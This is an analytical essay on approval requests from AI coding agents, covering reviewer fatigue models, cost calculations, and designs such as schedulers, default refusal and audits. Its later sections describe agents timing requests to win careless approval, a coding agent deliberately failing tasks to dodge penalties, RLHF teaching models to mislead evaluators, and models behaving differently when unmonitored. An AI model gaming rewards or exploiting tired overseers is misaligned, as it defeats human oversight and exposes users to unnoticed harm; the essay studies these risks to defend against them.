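A perfect halfway test reduces the loss from 100% to 75%. If the test catches 17% of errors, the loss is 96%, and if it catches 5%, the loss is 99%. A check that people mostly click through would therefore save hardly any rework while interrupting them just as often. Human approval also has no equivalent of the perfect final test, so if the developer misses the wrong database name at the end as well, the reporting tool goes into use with the error.

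Missed errors could also distort the model's inputs. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the agent's estimated success rate as it works, by counting successes and failures. Suppose the true rate is 90% per step, but the user notices only 17% of the errors. Only 1.7% of steps would then be recorded as failures, for a success rate of 98.3%. The program would remove most of the checks as a result, and it would remove even more if the user looked less carefully.

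### When more requests let more danger through

In the first model, an extra check wastes time but never makes the result worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Emre Turan, June 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a program called a *guard* gives each of the agent's actions a risk score. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run without a check, and the guard escalates the rest (sends them to a human reviewer). Lowering the threshold produces more requests.

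The reviewer's reliability *r*, which is their catch rate, depends on the load, or how many requests they have handled, and on a capacity *C*:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*)).

The reviewer is perfect until the load reaches *C*. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25:

- at a load of 25, *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 0 = 1
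- at a load of 50, *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5
- at a load of 65, *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2, and it stays there.

The guard can now allow dangerous actions itself by escalating too little, or escalate so much that the reviewer approves them. Turan simulated both failures using 125 actions of a coding agent, many chosen to be hard to classify.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
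|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating about two thirds of the actions is better than escalating all of them. The best rate is still high because the guard is poor at recognising danger in this set. It could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

The percentages are a poor guide to everyday work because 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, a far larger share than a developer would normally see. Turan labelled 52 of these as needing approval, such as deploying to a test environment, and a careful reviewer would often allow them. The guard can only allow an action or ask. An automated check like the one in Claude Code can also block an action without asking, so asking less often doesn't have to mean allowing more.

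The order of the requests matters as well as their number. If the guard escalates all 125 actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, the formula predicts that just over half of the dangerous ones will get through. If the 83 dangerous actions came first, only about 37% would get through. That is lower than the 42% at the best escalation rate, even though the reviewer handles every request. An agent rarely knows which actions are dangerous or has them all ready at once, but if several requests are waiting, it makes sense to show the riskiest first.

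### The assumed curve and the measured one

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption. Nobody fitted it to data from real reviewers. The finding that more requests can reduce safety follows from this curve. The simulation shows how large the effect would be if people tired this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Turan's model also sets a fresh reviewer's detection rate far too high, at 100%. The testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

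A simple example shows how much this matters. An agent proposes 100 actions, ten of which are dangerous, and the guard's 40 highest scores include eight of the ten. The reviewer can look at those 40 or at all 100. The expected number of dangerous actions they catch is

dangerous actions they see × their average catch rate.

Turan's formula with a capacity of 25 gives an average catch rate of 94% over 40 requests and 56% over 100. The other two rows in the table use figures from the tester study.

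| How reliable the reviewer is | Caught if they see the 40 riskiest | Caught if they see all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, capacity 25 | 7.5 of 10 | 5.6 of 10 |
| 17% for the first 50 requests, then 5% | 1.4 of 10 | 1.1 of 10 |
| 13.6% throughout | 1.1 of 10 | 1.4 of 10 |

In the second row, asking about everything is still worse, but the difference is small compared with the eight or nine dangerous actions that get through either way. Raising the catch rate on each request would stop far more of these actions than changing the number of requests.

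The conclusion reverses in the third row because, if each person's catch rate stays constant, more requests give them more chances to catch something. We can't tell from the tester study which row is right, since the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers. The safety case for sending fewer requests depends on individuals becoming less careful as they review more requests.

Some evidence from other kinds of review suggests that judgement changes with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the code in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their requests for changes halved. Averaged across reviewers, the approval rate rose less, from 30.5% to 36.6%, which suggests that the most active reviewers accounted for much of the overall rise. Approval rates alone can't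 show whether the reviewers became less careful.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of breast X-rays in which radiologists' rate of correct detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Anthropic's testers also dropped 12 percentage points, but that was about 70% of their original catch rate, compared with about a sixth for the radiologists. The radiologists' decline was also much slower than in Turan's formula, which subtracts 12 points over six requests once the reviewer is over capacity. Reading X-rays was the radiologists' main task, though, and they were looking for signs of disease.

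Zhang and colleagues had already built a program around the idea that Turan applied to agents. It divides a series of images between an AI classifier and a person, and counts how many the person has already judged. The simulated person's performance starts below its peak, improves briefly, and then declines along an S-shaped curve. The program learns by trial and error when an image is worth some of the person's remaining attention.

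It did better than programs that treated people as equally reliable all day. On a 100-point measure that averages accuracy over different divisions of the work, it scored 0.8 points higher than the best alternative when the simulated people hardly tired and 5 points higher when they tired quickly. If developers tire as slowly as the radiologists did, a complicated system for tracking their fatigue may not help much.

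Choosing well which decisions to send for approval can help even if reviewers don't tire. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, with false alarms held at 1%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agent that better identifies its doubtful decisions can presumably ask less often without becoming less safe.

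### What a joint model would need

The first model includes the user's time, but assumes that their judgement is perfect and that the agent can redo anything it gets wrong. In the second, judgement declines with the number of requests, but what the reviewer is doing when a request arrives has no effect. In a model for approval requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a mistake would need to depend on both what they are doing at the time and the earlier requests. The model would also need a penalty for irreversible harm.

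Let *d* be the chance that an action is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do and *c* the catch rate at a particular moment after *n* earlier requests. Then

expected cost of asking = interruption + waiting + *d* × (1 − *c*) × *H* + harm to later judgements.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected harm is *d* × *H*. Asking is worthwhile only if *d* × *c* × *H*, the harm that the reviewer is expected to prevent, exceeds the other costs. In Turan's cost table, a catastrophic action counts as 50 times as bad as a needless request. With a perfect reviewer, the agent should ask whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. With a catch rate of 17%, the threshold is about 12%, and with a catch rate of 5%, it is 40%.

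The calculation shows only that asking an inattentive person for approval provides little protection. If an action has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and the reviewer is tired, the agent would do better to block the action, wait, or ask somebody else than to go ahead.

The last term in the formula is the expected harm from using up attention. Suppose the agent will later ask about an irreversible action that has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case the harm would equal 1,000 minutes of work. If the testers' catch rate fell steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, each request lowered it by 0.24 percentage points. At that rate, each earlier request adds 0.0024 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.24 minutes of expected harm, or about 14 seconds, on top of the time the request itself takes. With Turan's drop of two points per request, it would add two minutes.

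### How the best checkpoint moves

Suppose the agent prepares `setup.py` in two steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and then runs it on the new server. If either step was wrong, the script overwrites records that nobody can restore, a loss equal to 100 minutes of work. The chance of this loss is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

As in the earlier examples, an interruption takes 6 minutes of the developer's time in the middle of the invoice bug and 1 minute at a breakpoint, and each minute the agent is idle counts as a quarter of a minute. A breakpoint will come in four minutes. The catch rates in this table are invented, and the totals leave out the time to fix an error the developer catches.

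| When the agent asks | Catch rate | Expected harm | Interruption and waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after running the script | Too late to help | 19.0 | 0 | 19.0 minutes |
| Before running it, at once, after 40 other requests | 20% | 15.2 | 6 | 21.2 minutes |
| Before running it, at the breakpoint, after 40 other requests | 50% | 9.5 | 2 | 11.5 minutes |
| Before running it, at the breakpoint, after 5 other requests | 80% | 3.8 | 2 | 5.8 minutes |

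With a perfect reviewer, the only loss from asking at once would be the 6 minutes of interruption. With a busy, tired reviewer, asking at once leads to a greater loss than not asking beforehand. Waiting 4 minutes makes the request worthwhile, and skipping 35 routine requests earlier in the session halves the remaining loss, assuming any mistakes in those 35 actions were easy to undo.

The irreversible step also changes where the check belongs. In the two-step example, a 90% success rate favoured a single check at the end. Here, the check has to come before the script runs, however reliable the agent is at the other steps. For a long job, the agent might ask for one check of the plan, to limit rework, and another just before the installation, with few requests in between.

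If the breakpoint were two hours away instead of four minutes, the idle time alone would count as 30 minutes lost, so the wait would need a limit, as in bounded deferral. The best limit would depend on how quickly the catch rate improves compared with the time lost by waiting, which researchers have not measured for approval requests.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Such a check would have protected the records on the server, provided the developer read the request. But if a company marked every shell command as high-stakes, the developer would again get dozens of prompts a day.

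## Whether an agent could time requests to win careless approval

A designer can schedule requests for moments when people judge them well, but an agent that controls its own timing could end up sending them when people judge them poorly. The developer might not notice, because a risky request that arrives while they are busy looks the same whatever the reason for its timing.

When a request arrives while the developer is busy, the timing will usually be accidental. The agent asks to run `setup.py` because it has reached that step, and the developer happens to be concentrating on the invoice bug. Harmless requests are just as likely to arrive then as dangerous ones.

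Training could also produce bad timing. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and a company might count each approved request as a success. If people approve some requests more readily at certain moments, such as when they are distracted, training will strengthen whatever led the agent to ask then. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the person was distracted.

Timing is deliberate only if the agent works out that the developer is distracted and asks then because it expects a less careful answer.

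### What the agent would need

To time its requests, whether by learning or deliberately, an agent needs some control over when it asks. Coding agents have limited control, since the approval prompt usually appears as soon as they try to run a command. But they choose the order of their steps and can often do other work first. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for missing information, ask a person for it, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while it works. So even an agent that gains nothing from careless approval has good reasons to vary when it asks.

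The agent also needs signs of the person's state, such as the time of day or how quickly the person answered the last few requests. An agent in a text window gets much less information than a system that logs every keystroke, but a weak sign may be enough if training covers millions of requests.

Finally, approval has to serve some goal of the agent's. In training, the goal is built into the reward. An agent that deliberately chooses when to ask might have no malicious aim and only want to finish the job, since it can't install the reporting tool if the developer refuses the command.

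### A reward for approval

Suppose the agent earns one point for each request the developer approves and nothing for a refusal, and can ask while the developer is busy or idle. Suppose also that the developer makes mistakes at the rates Jenkins and colleagues measured with browser warnings, using their 23% during a memory task for busy and their 9% after it for idle. Those rates combined both kinds of mistake, so applying them equally to approving a bad request and refusing a good one is an assumption.

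| | Busy moment | Idle moment |
|---|---|---|
| Bad request approved | 23% | 9% |
| Good request approved | 77% | 91% |

An agent gets the most approvals by making its bad requests when people are busy and its good ones when they are free. Training could teach it this timing by reinforcing whatever people approved.

This works only if something the agent can detect, such as the type of command, tends to go with bad requests. If it can't tell them apart and a share *d* of its requests are bad, the approval rates are

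- at busy moments, 0.77 − 0.54*d*
- at idle moments, 0.91 − 0.82*d*.

The approval rate is higher when the developer is idle, unless more than half of the requests are bad. An agent that couldn't recognise its own bad requests would therefore learn to ask when the developer is idle, which is what the developer would want.

The incentive is also weak when bad requests are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are bad. An agent that always asks at idle moments earns 901.8 points on average, and one that saves its bad requests for busy moments earns 903.2. The improvement is less than 0.2%, so an agent trained on noisy human responses might never learn to do this. If it did, wrongful approvals would rise from 0.9 to 2.3 per 1,000 requests, but a company that watched only the approval rate would miss the change, because that rate would only go from 90.2% to 90.3%.

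A penalty for refusals changes the calculation. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains a program that suggests edits as people type. In their simplified version, the program earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one they reject, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

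0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Under this reward, the agent in the example would never make the bad request, since its chances are 23% at best. With a reward of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.15, the threshold falls to 15%. The bad request then earns 0.08 on average at a busy moment and loses 0.06 at an idle one, so the agent would make it only when the developer is busy.

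The penalty for a refusal may need to be much larger with real reviewers. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after many prompts. To keep the agent from gaining on average by requesting such commands, the penalty would have to be about five times the reward for an approval at the early rate and 19 times at the later rate. The larger penalty would deter the agent from making any request with more than a 5% chance of refusal, including many doubtful ones that a person ought to see. It would also be useless or harmful if the agent could avoid it by acting without asking.

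### What silence means

The example has assumed that the developer always answers. In the web experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, about 80% of people ignored the message at busy moments, compared with about 23% while they waited for a page or a video. If an unanswered request counts as refused, a bad request succeeds only if the developer answers it and answers wrongly:

- at busy moments, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%
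- during waits, 0.77 × 0.09 = 6.9%.

The agent currently does better by asking during waits, even when its requests are bad. If silence counted as approval, asking at busy moments would reward the agent far more than it does now.

| What happens if nobody answers | Bad request succeeds at a busy moment | Bad request succeeds at an idle moment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer always answers | 23% | 9% |
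| Silence counts as refusal | 5% | 7% |
| Silence counts as approval | 85% | 30% |

If requests are refused by default, the developer approves 15% of good ones when busy and 70% while waiting. An agent rewarded for approvals would therefore make both good and bad requests when the developer has time to read them.

The reversal is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because it combines error rates from one experiment with response rates from another, which involved different people and messages. At boundaries between tasks, people ignored the message about 45% of the time, which would give a bad request a 5% chance of success, almost the same as at a busy moment. The few people who answer while busy may also be unusually careful or hasty.

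It also matters whether an unanswered request ever expires. If it stays open until someone answers, silence only delays the decision, and the developer chooses when to make it. If it expires but the agent can keep repeating it, the default for unanswered requests protects much less. The software would have to treat a repeat as the same request and keep it closed until the developer reopens it.

### Software that learns when to speak

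No published study seems to have shown an AI agent learning, or choosing, to ask for approval when a person is likely to be careless. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose its timing to avoid detection. But the research they describe on agents hiding failures is about unsupported results and fabricated files, so it is only indirect evidence about timing.

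The nearest commercial examples are systems that time phone notifications. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at LinkedIn that decides at regular intervals whether to send a user the next notification in their queue. It uses data on when the user last visited, how often they came that week and how many notifications they received in the past day. It is rewarded if they visit before the next decision. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a similar system that is also rewarded for predicted clicks.

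*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that chooses when to send notifications from the video app Douyin, which has more than a billion users. After each decision, it sets the time when it will next consider sending one. In a randomised 14-day test, it increased the number of days on which people used the app by 0.28%, and 1.9% fewer people turned notifications off. It also learned to send notifications more readily when a usually active person hadn't opened the app by evening, and less readily for a rarely active person.

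These systems show that software can learn to time its messages if it controls when to send them, has signs of the user's state and receives a reward. Their reward depends on visits, so it favours moments when people will pay at least some attention. An agent rewarded for approvals, however, would earn as much from a careless click on "allow" as from a careful one.

Cursor's suggestions are closer to approval requests, because the reward depends on what a developer accepts. After the training described above, the program made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. It learned when not to make a suggestion, but it doesn't delay a suggestion until a better moment. Jackson and his co-authors did not report whether the accepted code was correct.

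Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for training its coding agent, Composer, and can release an improved version every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the agent was editing less, and changed the reward.

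In another case, the company had been discarding examples in which Composer tried to use a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make these errors on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, since those failures then didn't count against it. In both cases, Composer had learned to distinguish work that would probably go badly from work that would go well. An agent would need the same ability in order to time its bad requests differently from its good ones.

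However, Composer's questions were a way to avoid penalties, and Cursor reported no sign that it asked them when users were distracted. The company also argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This argument is less reassuring for careless approvals than for broken code, because users tend to notice broken code, whereas a user who approves carelessly has missed the problem.

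### Training that rewards approval instead of merit

There is better evidence that training a model on people's judgements can make those judgements worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. The training made people more likely to approve of the model's answers but did not necessarily make the answers more correct.

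| Task | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, reward designed for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Answering questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The researchers did not intend to make the models misleading. When they trained on a more accurate reward, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the behavior. But the models learned to change the content of their answers and could not control when people read them. The experiment therefore supports only the general idea that a reward for approval can teach a model to exploit people's mistakes.

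An older example illustrates why intent isn't necessary. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched from a single camera angle and rewarded a program for grasping an object with a robotic claw. The program learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw appeared to be holding it. The program didn't need to understand cameras or want to deceive anyone, because people had rewarded the movements that looked right.

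Mitchell and colleagues describe how something similar could happen with approvals. A tired reviewer approves a plan because the explanation reads smoothly. If the company treats that approval as a success, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful too. They present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it. If the agent had any choice over when to ask, training could also reward it for asking at moments when reviewers are less careful.

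The evidence on deliberate timing is even less direct. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary rewards could widen the gap between how a model behaves when monitored and when unmonitored, but the effect depended largely on traits they had first given the model.

### Bad news on a Friday

People who can choose when others hear from them sometimes seem to exploit inattention. Observers have long suspected companies of releasing disappointing earnings when investors are distracted. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2009) found that share prices initially responded 15% less to Friday announcements, and that the delayed response was 70% larger. In an earlier version, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, they reported that Friday announcements were 45%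 more likely to contain a negative surprise.

The simple reading is that investors are thinking about the weekend and managers know it. But companies that announce on Fridays may differ from those that don't. Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, describes a test that he and two colleagues carried out in two steps:

1. They took companies that had made at least one Friday announcement and compared them with the rest, using only announcements from Monday to Thursday. The first group got weaker reactions on those days too.
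2. They then looked only at the companies that had announced on a Friday. The market reacted no differently to their Friday announcements than to their others.

On this evidence, the weak reactions had more to do with the companies than with the day. The result for earnings is still disputed because Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, report that in the United States it holds after the correction, while the results for other kinds of news disappear.

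The pattern reappears when timing is measured more precisely. Ed deHaan, Terry Shevlin and Jake Thornock studied more than 120,000 earnings announcements and measured attention directly, for example by counting news articles and web searches. According to Simmons (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, they found less attention after trading hours and on days when many companies reported, but not on Fridays. Companies released worse news at those quieter times. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, found the worst news on Friday *evenings*, when companies were also less likely to hold conference calls with investors.

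Managers meet all the conditions for deliberate timing because they choose the moment, can tell from a calendar when people are busy, and benefit if fewer people look closely. An agent seeking approval would be in a similar position, though managers also have reputations and a lifetime's experience of other people.

The earnings research is most useful as a guide to what would prove that an agent times its requests to win careless approval. If a company finds that developers wrongly approve more requests late in the afternoon, the agent may be timing its requests, or installations may tend to come at the end of a job and be harder to judge at any hour. DeHaan also pointed out that companies often move their announcements for innocent reasons, which makes it harder to detect the ones that do it to avoid attention. Agents that ask earlier or later to save time would make deliberate timing harder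 to detect in the same way.

### Taking the moment out of the agent's hands

The most direct protection is to let separate software control when a request appears. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an agent sends its requests for human input to an *orchestrator*, a program that coordinates the agents and decides whether to involve a person. Designers can also set some review points in advance and have other software enforce them.

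Wang and colleagues go further and calculate the schedule. A central controller decides which agents may submit a question and which question the person answers next. An agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. Across 864 simulated cases, their method lowered a combined measure of delays, searches and the person's time by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. But they assume that the person's answers are always correct, so a scheduler built this way would save time without accounting for whether a moment was good for judgement.

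Even a crude scheduler could reduce the share of bad requests that get approved. In the toy example, an agent that chooses when to ask gets 23% of its bad requests approved. If the developer is busy half the time and the scheduler delays each request by a random amount, the figure falls to about 16%. A scheduler that could reliably find idle moments would bring it down to 9%, but it would have to watch what the developer is doing and keep that information from the agent. The random delay needs no surveillance, but it interrupts people at bad moments as often as asking immediately does.

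A scheduler also gives little protection if the agent learns to anticipate it. The Douyin system has a separate filter that blocks notifications that come too soon after the last one or just after the user has been active. A blocked notification brought no reward, so the part of the system that chooses when to send learned to pick times the filter would allow, and the filter's pass rate rose by 12.3%. The engineers wanted this to happen, but with approvals it would be safer to leave the scheduler's decisions out of the agent's training and to judge the scheduler by something other than approvals.

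Refusing unanswered requests by default removes the agent's reward for asking people who won't answer, but it also stalls work. In the example, a good request at a busy moment has only a 15% chance of going through. Adding a scheduler would prevent much of this stalling, because most requests would then arrive when someone can answer them.

The scheduler still needs a maximum wait, as in bounded deferral. For a risky action, though, letting the request lapse when time runs out is usually safer than forcing a busy person to decide. LinkedIn's system also handles this decision separately, using a learning program to choose when to send notifications and independent rules to decide whether to send or drop one that is about to expire. But a maximum wait can't stop an agent from delaying the step that triggers the request.

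### Fewer moments to choose from

Grouping requests gives an agent less choice about when to ask, because the work largely determines the timing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. The person can then judge related actions side by side. But the agent can't wait until the end to ask if one of the steps is irreversible. Grouping also raises the stakes of each approval, since a developer can accept 20 unread changes with one click.

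Approving a plan further limits the agent's control over timing, because the person decides before the work begins. Claude Code users reject plans at a much higher rate than permission prompts, though this may be only because plans need changing more often. An approved plan also shows roughly when each risky step is due, so the software can use it to make unnoticed delays harder for the agent.

The agent may not follow the plan that a person approved. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Approval protects them only if other software blocks any action outside the plan, and a plan detailed enough to enforce may take a long time to read. A step such as "Install the reporting tool" is quick to approve but permits almost anything `setup.py` might contain.

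Changing the reward would address the incentive directly. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its coding assistant for the share of suggestions people accepted. It realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to count how much accepted code people kept. An agent could similarly earn credit only for approvals that users didn't later regret. This would catch a mistake in the invoice program, which someone would eventually fix, but not a leak of customer data that nobody noticed.

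*MONA* (2025) considers how an overseer should arrive at the approval that a model is trained on. Its method rewards the model only for the overseer's opinion of its current step, not for results several steps later. On that principle, an agent would gain nothing by holding a request back until the overseer is careless. This protection is weaker if overseers score a step by continuing from it themselves and seeing what reward they get, because the agent can then gain by nudging them towards a bad next step. An agent that happened to ask at a busy moment would also still receive the careless approval as its immediate reward.

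### Test requests and audits

None of these measures shows whether developers are catching bad requests. A company could find out by planting harmless test requests, as Anthropic did. It could measure the effect of timing only if the scheduler placed the tests at random moments and recorded what the developer was doing.

If the true catch rates were 77% at busy moments and 91% at idle ones, a company would need about 106 tests at each kind of moment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At one test per developer per day, a single developer would need most of a working year. A team of 20 would need about 11 working days, or somewhat longer if colleagues differ a lot in how careful they are.

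Every test also takes up attention, and in the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, it would tire the reviewer like any other request. People who expect tests could instead read more carefully, but they might then watch mainly for the kind of danger that tests contain.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to assess performance. Reviewers who knew this would have a reason to refuse anything that looked like a test, which would raise the measured catch rate without improving their judgement.

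To audit an agent's timing, reviewers can go back over a company's past requests, identify the ones that deserved refusal, and check whether these arrived at busy moments more often than the harmless ones did. If the developer is busy half the time and timing has nothing to do with risk, about 20 of 40 bad requests should have come at busy moments, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 14 and 26. Thirty would be a clear warning. If one request in a hundred is bad, collecting 40 bad ones takes 4,000 requests, or 80 days at 50 a day. The reviewers also need to find the bad requests that the developer refused, because leaving them out would make the agent's timing look suspicious even if it had nothing to do with risk.

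Review times are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either could mean that people have stopped reading or that they have got better at the job, so the company would still need some test requests to tell which.

An audit would face the same objection as the research on Friday announcements, since risky commands may cluster at busy times for innocent reasons. Comparing only commands of the same type would help, much as Vedrashko compared companies with themselves. Random delays would help more, because the company could compare the times when the agent submitted its requests with the times the scheduler randomly chose to show them. If bad requests clustered at busy times when the agent submitted them, but not when the developer saw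 them, that would suggest the clustering came from the agent's choices or the structure of its work. If developers approved a larger share of the bad requests shown at busy times than of those shown at other times, the difference would be due to the timing.
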